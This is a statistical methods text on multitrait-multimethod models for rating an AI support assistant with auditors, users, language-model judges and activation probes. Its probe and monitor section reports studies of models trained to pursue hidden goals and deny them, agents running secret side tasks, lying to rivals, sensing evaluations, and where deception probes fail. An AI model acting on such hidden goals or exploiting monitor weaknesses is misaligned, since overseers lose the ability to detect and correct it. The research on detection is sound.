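| Average of a pool | T_J − average over the pool | Random draws from one pool, whose members share a scale | Did this judge score it higher than the pool would on average? |

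The residual in the top row is the observer factor of the CT-C(M−1) model. Psychologists call the model with plain differences the latent difference model, and the model with deviations from the observers' average the latent means model. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* (Hintz, Geiser and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both with parents who rate their child's inattention. Suppose the mother's true score is 2.5 and the father's is 1.5. In the latent difference model with the mother as reference, the trait is 2.5 and the father under-reports by 1 point. In the latent means model, the trait is 2, the mother over-reports by 0.5 and the father under-reports by 0.5. The two models fit equally well because they only rearrange the same true scores.

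The latent means model measures bias against the average of the observers in the study, as *CyclicJudge* and *GIM* do. If the reference is instead the average of the pool that judges are drawn from, it stays the same when a different judge is drawn.

Geiser and colleagues require strong invariance (equal loadings and intercepts) for the latent difference and latent means models. The auditor and the user might meet this requirement, but the probe cannot. If the company uses the latent difference model, it can leave out the probe and still compare the user with the auditor. If it uses the latent means model with all three observers, the probe's arbitrary unit distorts their average, and therefore the bias calculated for each of them.

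The residual has no such requirement. An earlier study that Geiser and colleagues cite used a battery of ability tests as the reference for ratings of children's giftedness by the children themselves, their parents and their teachers.

*A comparison of method effects in two confirmatory factor models* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes individual, conditional and general bias. In an earlier example, the auditor's true score on a transcript was 3 and the user's was 9, while their averages over all transcripts were 6 and 8. The individual bias is the gap between their true scores on this transcript, 6 points. The conditional bias is the average gap on transcripts where the auditor's true score is 3. The expected user score on those transcripts is 6.2, so the conditional bias is 3.2 points. The general bias is the average gap over all transcripts, 2 points. The residual of 2.8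 is the individual bias minus the conditional bias.

### Two transcripts

Suppose the company standardises each observer's true scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in severity and keeps the arithmetic simple. The auditor's and user's true scores correlate at 0.6, so either observer's expected score is 0.6 times the other's score.

| | Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 |
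|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score | 1 | 2 |
| User's score | 1 | 1.5 |
| User's residual, auditor as reference | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Auditor's residual, user as reference | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| User minus auditor | 0 | −0.5 |
| User minus the average of the two | 0 | −0.25 |

The user and the auditor both score transcript 1 as 1. Users give an average of 0.6 to transcripts that the auditor scores 1, so with the auditor as reference, the user over-reports by 0.4 on this transcript. The auditor also gives an average of 0.6 to transcripts that users score 1, so with the user as reference, the auditor over-reports by 0.4. Both statements are true because they compare this transcript with different sets of transcripts. By the plain difference between the two scores, neither observer over-reports.

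On transcript 2, the user's residual is 1.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.3, which counts as over-reporting, but the difference from the auditor's score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which counts as under-reporting. The user was less positive than the auditor, but more positive than users usually are about a transcript that the auditor scores 2.

If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the user's residual and the plain difference have opposite signs on about 15% of transcripts. On about 30%, each observer over-reports relative to the other, or each under-reports.

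The average of all observers also has a weakness as a reference, because adding an observer can change the bias of the others. If the probe joins and scores transcript 2 at 0.1, the average falls from 1.75 to 1.2. The user's bias then changes from −0.25 to +0.3, although neither the user nor the auditor has changed a score.

### Mothers, fathers and teachers again

Geiser and colleagues analysed their hyperactivity ratings using each definition. The table gives the results for fathers and teachers, with mothers as the reference where the definition needs one.

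| | Residual | Plain difference | Deviation from the average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers' average bias | 0 by definition | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Teachers' average bias | 0 by definition | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Correlation between fathers' and teachers' bias | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.73 |

The residual in a regression always averages zero, so the teachers' lower scores show up only in the intercept. The simple difference between fathers' and mothers' scores is zero on average. But fathers seem to over-report when compared with the average of all three observers, because the teachers' lower scores pull that average down.

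Much of the variation in the bottom row comes from how the three measures are calculated. If the three true scores were unrelated and had equal variances, the residuals would correlate at 0. The plain differences would correlate at 0.5, because both subtract the mother's score. The deviations from the average would correlate at −0.5, because the three deviations must sum to zero. An analyst should therefore not interpret −0.73 as evidence that fathers and teachers have opposite biases.

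As an illustration, Geiser and colleagues also tried the model for raters drawn at random from a pool. It did not fit the three raters together (chi-square = 378, 31 degrees of freedom), but it did fit mothers and fathers alone (chi-square = 7, 8 degrees of freedom). The good fit does not make mothers and fathers interchangeable, because a child's mother is not drawn at random from a pool of parents.

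### Does bias grow with the trait?

The company may want to know whether users are most generous to the worst transcripts. The answer depends on the reference, as an analysis by Hintz and colleagues of inattention ratings for 752 children illustrates. With mothers as reference, the gap between the parents followed this line:

father − mother = 0.18 − 0.16 × mother + residual

Where the mother's true score is 3, fathers therefore score 0.3 lower on average. The same calculation can be done with fathers as the reference, using the published variances of 0.759 for mothers and 0.761 for fathers and the covariance of 0.637. The slope is again −0.16, and where the father's score is 3, mothers score about 0.35 lower. The first result is therefore not enough to conclude that fathers overlook serious symptoms. Each parent seems to overlook what the other reports, because the two correlate at 0.84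 and not at 1.

The pattern disappears in the latent means model because the covariance between the parents' gap and their average is half the difference between the two variances, which is almost zero here. The gap between user and auditor behaves in the same way. It correlates with the auditor's score at −0.45 when the auditor is the reference, and the correlation with the user's score is the same when the user is the reference. The company should check both correlations before it concludes that users overlook bad transcripts.

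### Changing the reference

The choice of reference also affects which observers appear to share a bias. The company's true scores correlate at 0.6 for auditor and user, 0.4 for auditor and probe, and 0.3 for user and probe. With the user as reference, the correlation between the auditor's and the probe's observer factors is

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3) / √(0.64 × 0.91) = 0.22 / 0.76 = 0.29

The table repeats the calculation for each reference.

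| Reference | Consistency of the other two | Correlation between their observer factors |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | User 0.36, probe 0.16 | 0.08 |
| User | Auditor 0.36, probe 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Probe | Auditor 0.16, user 0.09 | 0.55 |

An analyst who uses the auditor as the reference will find that the user and the probe deviate from the auditor almost independently. With the user as the reference, the analyst will find that the auditor and the probe share a moderate bias, and with the probe as the reference, that the auditor and the user share a strong one. All three descriptions come from the same three correlations and fit them equally well.

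### A context that raises everyone's scores

Suppose the company adds the assistant to its phone app, where customers ask simpler questions. All observers report in both contexts. The auditor's and the users' scores are both 0.5 higher in the app, on average. The plain difference between them does not change, but the user's residual shifts by

0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2

Users therefore seem to over-report in the app. With the user as reference, the auditor's residual also shifts by 0.2, and the auditor seems to over-report there. With 500 transcripts per context, the standard error of this shift would be about 0.05 if the marks contained no random error, so the company would find a highly significant user bias that depends on the context.

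Whether the 0.2 is an artefact depends on why the slope is below 1. Perhaps the auditor and the user both respond fully to the transcript's real quality, and 40% of the variance in each one's scores comes from their own view. The slope is then 0.6, but a real improvement raises both scores equally, so the shift in the residual is an artefact. Alternatively, the auditor's true score may be exactly what the company means by freedom from false reassurance, while users' scores rise by only 0.6 points for each point it rises. A real improvement of 0.5 should then raise users' scores by 0.3, and something else, such as a more reassuring design, must explain the other 0.2. Both accounts imply a correlation of 0.6, so the company cannot use the correlation to choose between them.

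Plain differences are not neutral either. If users' scores rose by only 0.3 in the app, their residual would not change, but the plain difference would make them seem to under-report there by 0.2. Deviations from the average of all observers have a similar problem. If the auditor's and the user's scores each rise by 0.5 and the probe's stays the same, the average rises by 0.33, and both humans seem to over-report by 0.17. The company should therefore first report how much each observer's own average changed.

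This comparison requires every observer to report in both contexts. In the Spanish study, parents saw the children at home and teachers saw them at school. Geiser and colleagues offer two explanations for the teachers' lower hyperactivity scores. Teachers may use a different standard because they see many more problems than most parents, or the structure of the school day may reduce hyperactive behaviour. Changing the reference observer cannot separate these explanations, because the observer and the context change together. The company would face the same problem if only website customers filled in the form.

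### Choosing a reference

Researchers often choose the observer they consider most valid as the reference. Geiser and colleagues give the example of an intelligence test, which most people would trust more than a person's own estimate of their IQ. By that standard, the company would choose the auditor. However, if the auditor shares an error with the other observers, every bias measured against the auditor will be inaccurate, as with the contaminated anchors.

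A different observer may have better access to what is being measured. Outsiders cannot easily observe some emotions, so self-reports may be the better reference for those. If the company wanted to know how calm its customers felt, it would have to use their own reports as the reference. Hintz and colleagues chose mothers as the reference because earlier research suggested that mental health professionals consider them best informed about their children's symptoms.

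When theory offers little guidance, researchers usually choose the most distinctive method as the reference, such as a cortisol measurement alongside several ratings of stress. This prevents similar observers from defining the trait simply because they outnumber a different one. Suppose three language model judges correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.5 with the auditor. With the auditor as reference, any two judges' observer factors correlate at (0.9 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.87, so the analyst can see that the judges agree in ways the auditor's reports don't explain. With one of the judges as reference, it predicts 81% of the variance in another judge's true scores but only 25% of the auditor's, so the auditor appears to be the outlier. But if the company chose its reference by distinctiveness alone, it would choose the probe, and the trait would then be whatever the classifier happens to detect.

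The choice between these grounds can depend on the purpose of the study. If the company wants a cheaper replacement for the auditor, it needs to know how well the other observers predict the auditor's scores. If it wants to find out which honest answers still leave customers worried, the user is the better reference.

Hintz and colleagues prefer to use the observers' average as the standard when the observers are similar and none stands out, as when several friends rate the same person. They advise against using model fit to choose between a reference observer and an average. This advice matters when the relation between trait and bias is curved, for example if parents agree about very mild and very severe symptoms but not about those in between. The latent difference and latent means models then no longer fit equally well, but the better fit does not show whether a reference observer or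 an average makes more sense as the standard.

### Reporting more than one

*Neglect the Structure of Multitrait-Multimethod Data at Your Peril* (Castro-Schilo, Widaman and Grimm, 2013) analysed ratings of 775 first-graders by mothers, fathers and teachers. The table shows some of the standardised effects under three models. Mothers' ratings alone approximate the trait in a model with mothers as the reference, but they still contain random error.

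| Effect | Teachers as reference | Mothers' ratings alone | A factor for every observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being African American rather than White, on externalizing problems | 0.134 | −0.031 | 0.032 |
| Being a boy, on social problems | 0.107 | −0.006 | 0.025 |
| Mother's depression, on social problems | 0.070 | 0.193 | 0.071 |

The standard errors are about 0.04 in the columns for teachers and mothers, and 0.05 to 0.06 in the last column. With teachers as reference, African American children have more externalizing problems and boys have more social problems. Neither effect appears in the mothers' ratings, where the mother's own depression matters more. Castro-Schilo and colleagues suggest that the ethnic difference may come more from the teachers' perception than from the children. They also warn that someone who fitted only the model with teachers as reference might recommend a programme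 for boys' social problems. They advise fitting several models and reporting any differences in the conclusions.

Following this advice takes the company little extra work. It should choose its main reference before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most convenient one, and then repeat the analysis with another reference and with plain differences. If it also publishes the averages, standard deviations and correlations of the true scores, readers can calculate the results for the other references themselves.

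Some conclusions will hold whichever observer is the reference. Suppose users' scores rise by 0.8 in the app and the auditor's by 0.5. With the auditor as reference, users over-report in the app by 0.5 if we measure bias by the residual and by 0.3 if we measure it by the difference. With the user as reference, the auditor's residual hardly changes (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.02). This is much stronger evidence that the users changed than when both scores rise by 0.5.

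### Causes or definitions

Researchers also disagree about what an observer factor is. Some regard it as a cause, such as a user's weakness for a friendly tone, which affects the marks whatever statistical model the analyst uses. Others regard it as a quantity the analyst defines from true scores, as one can define the difference between two temperatures.

Castro-Schilo and colleagues are closer to the causal view. They apply Campbell and Fiske's idea of the trait-method unit to the reference observer too, so every observer should have its own factor, as in the correlated traits–correlated methods (CT-CM) model. They simulated data from this model with three traits, three observers and 500 cases per data set. They also added outside variables that affected both the traits and the observer factors.

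The two models differed most when each outside variable raised a trait by 0.5 and lowered an observer factor by 0.5. CT-C(M−1) then estimated the effects on the traits at only 0.24 to 0.27. CT-CM's estimates were much closer, averaging 0.55 to 0.59, but it failed to converge in 69 of 100 data sets. Where it converged, its estimates varied about three times as much between data sets as those from CT-C(M−1), but its typical error for the first trait was still smaller, at 0.17 compared with 0.27. When the outside variables were outcomes instead of predictors, CT-CM converged in at least 93 of 100 data sets, and its estimates averaged close to 0.5.

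CT-CM unsurprisingly did well on data generated from CT-CM, as Castro-Schilo and colleagues acknowledge. In their comment on the study, Geiser and colleagues question whether CT-CM is a more plausible account of how real data arise, and they want researchers to define every latent variable explicitly. On this view, an estimate of 0.24 need not be a mistake. The trait in CT-C(M−1) is the reference observer's true score, which includes the reference's own peculiarities. A variable that raises the trait itself and lowers the reference's own factor has only a weak effect on that score. Only readers who assume that the reference's true score is the trait itself will misread the estimate, but many will assume this.

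The company's correlations illustrate why researchers can rarely resolve the dispute with data. Suppose the transcript's real quality causes all the agreement among the three observers, whose own factors are independent. The correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 then imply that quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the auditor's true scores (0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.80), 45% in the user's and 20% in the probe's. The auditor's own factor accounts for the remaining 20% of the auditor's variance, whereas CT-C(M−1) with the auditor as reference gives the auditor no factor. Both models reproduce the correlations exactly. The company learns more from the causal model, but only because that model assumes that no two observers share an error, and observers of AI systems often do.

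If the causal model is right, a change in quality that raises the auditor's scores by 0.5 raises the users' by 0.375. The users' residual then rises by 0.075 and the plain difference falls by 0.125, although no observer's bias has changed.

An earlier exchange concerned the unequal treatment of observers in CT-C(M−1). Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman had proposed a different model for response styles in 2006, in which a random intercept raises or lowers all of a person's answers. When they compared the models on the Life Orientation Test, a questionnaire about optimism, they found the CT-C(M−1) results hard to interpret and objected to the model's asymmetry.

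Geiser, Eid and Nussbeck reply in *On the meaning of the latent variables in the CT-C(M–1) model* (2008) that these difficulties come from misinterpreting the factors. They also offer a restricted version of the model that fits equally well with any reference. The company's regression between true scores has this property too. Castro-Schilo and colleagues note that in less restricted versions, changing the reference changes the fit as well as the estimates.

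The reply deals with the statistical objection, but M_U still cannot show how generous a user is in general.

Maul discusses operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure that measures it. On this view, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer measure two different properties, and neither can distort "the temperature". Maul concludes that method effects make sense only if the thing measured exists independently of the method. Defining the trait as the auditor's true score comes close to operationalism, because the auditor can then never be wrong about the trait. The company presumably doesn't believe that the auditor is never wrong, since an auditor can overlook that nobody issued a refund.

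Marsh and colleagues describe CT-CM as a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because of its convergence problems. Their own framework has no observer factors. They estimate the correlations among the true scores and test Campbell and Fiske's criteria directly on them, giving traits and methods equal status. They cite Campbell and Fiske's remark that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be a trait another wants to measure. In their example the "methods" are school subjects, and few people would call a student's particular interest in physics bias.

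The company also wants to know which transcripts users see differently, so it needs more than correlations. It can use the residual for this if it describes the result accurately. It can say that users scored a transcript 0.3 standard deviations higher than the auditor's score predicts, which is correct whether observer factors are causes or definitions. To say that users are biased by 0.3, it also needs evidence that the auditor's score is the right standard.

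## Interpretability probes and automated monitors as observers

The probe is the hardest of the company's observers to interpret. An auditor can explain a mark and a judge has a written rubric, but a probe's score comes from a formula with thousands of unnamed terms.

### From activations to a score

While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, calculate the score of transcript x at layer ℓ as

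s_ℓ(x) = w_ℓ · h_ℓ(x) / κ_ℓ + b_ℓ

Here h contains the activations at one token near the end of the transcript, which are between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers depending on the model. The weights are w, κ is the typical size of h at that layer, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that transcripts with one label get high scores and those with the other label get low ones. The language model does not change.

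Suppose there were only three activations, 2, 1 and −1, with weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, κ = 1 and b = 0.1. The score would be 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65.

That probability depends on the training data. If half of the training transcripts contain a falsehood but only 2% of the company's do, the odds of a falsehood are 49 times lower in the company's transcripts. The same score then corresponds to a probability of 3.6%, if the two sets are otherwise alike. Doubling w and b would also change the probability, but it would not change how the transcripts are ranked. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 0.6 does not correspond to any of the auditor's marks.

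A probe also uses different information from a judge that reads the transcript. Activations can reflect a system prompt that the judge never sees, or something the model learned in training but did not state in the transcript. The training labels determine what the probe's score measures. With labels for politeness, the same activations and formula would give a politeness probe.

### Monitors that read the text

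A prompted monitor is a language model instructed to flag another model's misbehaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that researchers commonly treat such monitors as a kind of language model judge. They tested 22 models on 3,010 answers, half of which contained misbehaviour, and found that monitors that missed fewer cases generally raised more false alarms. Differences in severity would produce this pattern, because a severe monitor flags more answers whether or not they contain misbehaviour. A prompted monitor that reads the same transcript as the judges usually belongs in their pool, and the company can test it in the same way. A monitor that also reads the assistant's hidden reasoning has information the judges lack, so it belongs outside the pool.

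Some probes are closer to judges than their design suggests. In *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), nine commercial and open models carried out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The researchers then fed the finished transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. Like a judge, such a probe has only the transcript to go on, so it cannot detect anything that the original model represented internally but did not write. The scale of its scores is still arbitrary, however.

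### Shared labels and inherited errors

Suppose the company trains its probe on the judges' marks. As before, a judge's mark is t + c + e, where t is how free the transcript actually is of false reassurance, c is the error that all judges share, and e is the remaining error. The probe cannot learn to reproduce e if nothing in the activations predicts it. But if the judges mark too generously whenever the assistant sounds confident, and confidence can be detected from the activations, the probe will learn to score confident transcripts too highly as well. Its score is then roughly t + c + f, where f is the error from imperfect training.

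If the variances are 1 for t, 0.8 for c, 0.4 for e and 0.2 for f, the probe's correlation with a new judge mark is 1.8/√(2.0 × 2.2) = 0.86, but its correlation with t is only 1/√2.0 = 0.71. A company that validated the probe against its judges would therefore overestimate how well it tracks t.

Training more probes on the same labels barely helps. If their values of f are independent, two probes correlate at 0.90, and averaging any number of them raises the correlation with t from 0.71 to at most 0.75. Even this gain may not appear, because a linear probe usually has one best solution, which training approaches from any random start. To get a pool of distinct linear probes, the company would have to train each one on a different sample of transcripts, and the probes would still share the error in the labels.

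McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. GPT-4o labelled both their training and their test data, so the probes may have learned only what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes". In a check on part of the data, people agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with one another. This agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's definition is eccentric, but people and GPT-4o could still share errors. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the transcripts for both training and testing, so the probes' test results measure agreement with that judge.

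### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

Most of the labels in *Telling FIBS* come from how the researchers built the data rather than from a judge's opinion. FIBS is a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a "knowing falsehood", a statement the model believes is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if the transcript clearly supports the claim, if the model states it once nothing pushes the model to say otherwise, or if training required the model to learn it. The training data rely almost entirely on the first criterion. In about three quarters of the transcripts, for instance, a user asks a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and the earlier conversation determines whether the reply is true.

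The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones to a small transformer, for each of nine open-weight models. They first tested the probes on agents that used tools, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a case with the property scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guesswork. The best probes reached 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best prompted monitors. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. There, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than a monitor running on Kimi K3.

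The monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt, whereas the probes read the activations of an agent that had been given the instruction for the side task. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from access to this information rather than from better judgement. This hardly matters to a company that wants a detector, but it is a reason not to treat the probe as a better judge.

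Three further tests used falsehoods that a reader of the transcript may be unable to recognise:

- **Hints.** The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten, then gave hints towards another answer. The probe had to tell whether the new answer departed from the old one. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model upwards, the transformer probe was nearly perfect.
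- **Political censorship.** Models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, some truthfully and some not. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.
- **Hidden goals.** Eight versions of one Qwen model had learned to pursue a secret goal and to deny it. The same denial is a lie from one version and true from another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

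The censorship test is weaker evidence of unique information than the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a judge with the right knowledge can recognise these falsehoods. The test is relevant to a company whose available judges all share the same censorship. It also left out every answer Haiku was unsure about.

The hidden-goal test comes closest to proving that activations contain information the text lacks. However, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably made the cases clearer than usual. The model's output probabilities also contained the information missing from the text. A simpler method, which asks the model whether it told the truth and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, against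 0.908 for the transformer probe.

One version steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its denials of this goal to business customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-tier role the model does not believe it has the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the version with an AUROC of 0.63, and support it with a test in which the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. This is plausible, but each such explanation needs its own test, because a researcher could explain away almost any miss by saying that the model did not hold the belief at that moment.

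### Probes that respond to something else

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two earlier deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on responses that were not meant to deceive anyone. Both probes classified 87 to 100% of responses as deceptive when the model answered sarcastically, played a game in which only wrong answers count, or recited an actor's line that contained an excuse. The probes did better on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, with false positives below 36%.

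Whether these are errors depends on what the probe is for. A detector of false sentences should flag a sarcastic answer, because the answer is false, but a detector of attempts to deceive should not. The two probes also differed on answers given in the role of a medieval peasant, of which one flagged 96% and the other 4%. Both probes read the same model but were trained on different data, which probably explains the difference. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes, one of which was trained on unfinished sentences but scored complete answers. Even so, the company should check what its own probe does when the assistant quotes a scam email that promises a refund.

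A single word can have the same effect. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency".

A probe can rank cases backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell the truth about it to an ally and the opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true bit from the prescribed answer, because the two are always equal in those conversations and differ only with rivals. For a Gemma model that had learned to lie to rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in the last layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

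The second result shows that the model still represented the truth, though an analyst with only the first result might conclude otherwise. However, the better probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Probes that learned from allies alone were not reversed for two other models, where their AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969. Those models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

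The company could make the same mistake. If every accurate answer in its training data follows the customer-service script and every inaccurate one departs from it, the probe may learn to detect the script. When a policy change makes a scripted promise false, the probe will still score it highly.

Probes can also diverge from what a model says about itself. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied whether 11 models could distinguish tests from real use. A probe scored 400 descriptions of such situations, and each model also classified them in words. Some of the results were:

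| Model | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |

Across all 11 models, the two measures correlate at −0.09, so there is no sign that models with stronger probe results also have stronger behavioural results. With so few models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.54.

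Manek interprets the gap as internal information that the models do not express, but part of it has simpler explanations. The AUROC is from the layer that scored best on the test items, which favours the probe. Accuracy also depends on a model's threshold for calling an item a test, so a model that calls every item a test has an accuracy of 0.5 even if its output probabilities rank the items well. And the small Llama model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items.

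### Valid information or a fault

A probe and an auditor can disagree even when both are right, because they may measure different properties. The table compares the company's definition of false reassurance with what a perfect probe for knowing falsehoods would detect.

| Case | False reassurance? | Correct probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result shows no refund, and the assistant says that one is on its way | Yes | High |
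| The database wrongly shows a refund, and the assistant passes this on | Yes | Low |
| The database wrongly shows no refund, and the assistant says there is one | No | High |
| The assistant quotes a scam email that promises a refund | No | Low |

In the second and third cases, the probe's result conflicts with the definition, but the probe is not faulty. A high score in the fourth case would be a fault. The correlation between probe and auditor cannot distinguish these situations, but several experiments can.

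One experiment keeps the text constant and changes what the model has learned or been told, as in the hidden-goal test. If the score changes in the right direction, it carries information that no reader could get from the text. A second experiment keeps the property constant and changes the wording, as Gupta and colleagues did with sarcasm and recital. The score should then stay the same. A third uses cases where two explanations make opposite predictions, such as scripted promises that are false.

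The company can also use a record that neither the judges nor the probe's training labels drew on. For a probe of knowing falsehoods, this should be a log of the tool results that the assistant received, and not the customer's later bank statement. Suppose the judges' average and the probe correlate at 0.4 with each other, and at 0.5 and 0.4 with the record. With the judges' average as reference, the probe's observer factor correlates with the record at

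(0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5)/√(1 − 0.16) = 0.2/0.92 = 0.22

The probe therefore adds some valid information. If it had correlated with the record at only 0.2, the result would be zero, and its disagreements with the judges would contain no information about the record.

McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with that of a language model monitor often gave better results than either alone, even when the monitor was the weaker of the two. The two observers must therefore have made partly different errors. But GPT-4o produced the test labels, so the improvement is in predicting GPT-4o's labels.

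### Modelling a probe's scores

The company should put the probe's continuous score into the latent-variable model rather than its alarms, because the same scores can make the alarm look nearly useless or perfect, depending on the threshold. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979, based on 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 others. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them.

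Reducing a score to an alarm also weakens its correlations. If a normally distributed probe score correlates with the auditor's score at 0.4, an alarm for the top 1% of probe scores correlates with the auditor's score at only 0.11. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, which has a similar effect, so the score s is preferable to the probability. The company's marks run from bad to good, so it should reverse the sign of a probe that gives high scores to falsehoods.

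The company also needs at least two indicators, but its averages over odd and even messages are not fully independent, because activations for a later message also depend on earlier ones. An accident of wording early in a conversation may therefore affect both averages, and the model will include its effect in the probe's observer factor.

Follow-up questions are another way to get two scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, fill in the answer "Yes." and then "No.", and take the difference between the two probe scores. If the topic of fraud raises both scores equally, the difference does not change. Two differently worded questions give two indicators, but they should measure the same thing. On one benchmark, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen model and by at most 0.06 for Qwen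 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

The probe also needs its own intercept and loading, and both can change when the company retrains it. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 system prompts. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes scored 1.000 on new conversations with allies, but on new conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A company that retrains its probe for every version of the assistant may therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the assistant.

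Keeping the old probe is not always better than retraining it. When the Gemma model had to infer the bit instead of reading it, an unchanged probe's score fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

Even when a probe's loading is freely estimated, the model assumes it is the same for all transcripts. If the loading is 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half, as can happen with a reversed probe, the probe's overall covariance with the trait may be zero. The estimated loading will then be near zero, even though the probe is strongly related to the trait in both halves. The company should plot the probe's scores against the auditor's separately for each kind of conversation.

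The model must also let the probe's observer factor correlate with those of the other observers. In the example with inherited errors, suppose the auditor's true score equals t. The judges' common departure from t is c and the probe's is c + f, so the two departures correlate at 0.8/√(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.89. If the model fixes this correlation at zero, it has to account for the agreement elsewhere, for instance through inflated loadings. A high estimated correlation could mean that the probe inherited the judges' error, or that the probe and the judges both detect something the auditor overlooks.

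### A probe as the reference

A probe makes sense as the reference if the question is about the model's internal state and the probe has passed tests like those above. For example, a researcher may want to know what share of a model's lies human readers can recognise. When a lie and an honest denial have the same wording, readers can't tell them apart from the text, so their judgements can't define the trait. The probe's labels should then come from how the researcher built the cases, because a probe trained on a judge's labels would reproduce the judge's standard.

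False reassurance depends on what is true for the customer, not on what the assistant represents. In the company's data, the auditor and the user seemed to share a strong bias when the probe was used as the reference, but that conclusion would be only as reliable as the probe's training labels.

An observer with access to activations may become more useful, even where it is not the reference. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

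## One model for a pool of judges and several fixed observers

The support company's transcripts have marks from judges drawn at random and from an auditor, a user and a probe. Koch and colleagues put both kinds of observer into one two-level model. They object to averaging the judges' marks and treating the result as one more fixed observer, because this discards the differences between judges. They also object to fitting two separate models, because nobody can then compare the pool with the fixed observers.

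### The pool as one more distinct observer

Each judge's report is a row at the lower level, as in the two-level model for the pool alone. The upper level has one row per transcript, which now includes the marks of the auditor, the user and the probe as well as the pool's average view.

Let P be the average true score that all judges in the pool would give transcript t. The true score of judge r is then

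P_t + M_rt

where M is again the judge's own deviation from the pool. Since P has one value per transcript, the analyst can regress it on the auditor's true score T, just as with the user's true score:

P_t = a_J + b_J T_t + C_t

C is the pool's common deviation, the part of the judges' shared view that the auditor's score does not predict. Adding random error gives the equation for a judge's mark, shown here below the one for a user's:

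Y_tU = a_U + b_U T_t + M_tU + E_tU

Y_rt = a_J + b_J T_t + C_t + M_rt + E_rt

As before, these are the equations for each observer's first mark.

Suppose all true scores are standardised and b_J is 0.6. The auditor scores a transcript at −1, so we expect the pool to average −0.6, but it averages +0.2, which makes C = +0.8. One judge has a true score of −0.1, so this judge's M is −0.3. The judge is more severe than the pool on this transcript but still 0.5 more generous than we would expect from the auditor's score. If the company replaced this judge with another from the pool, only M would change.

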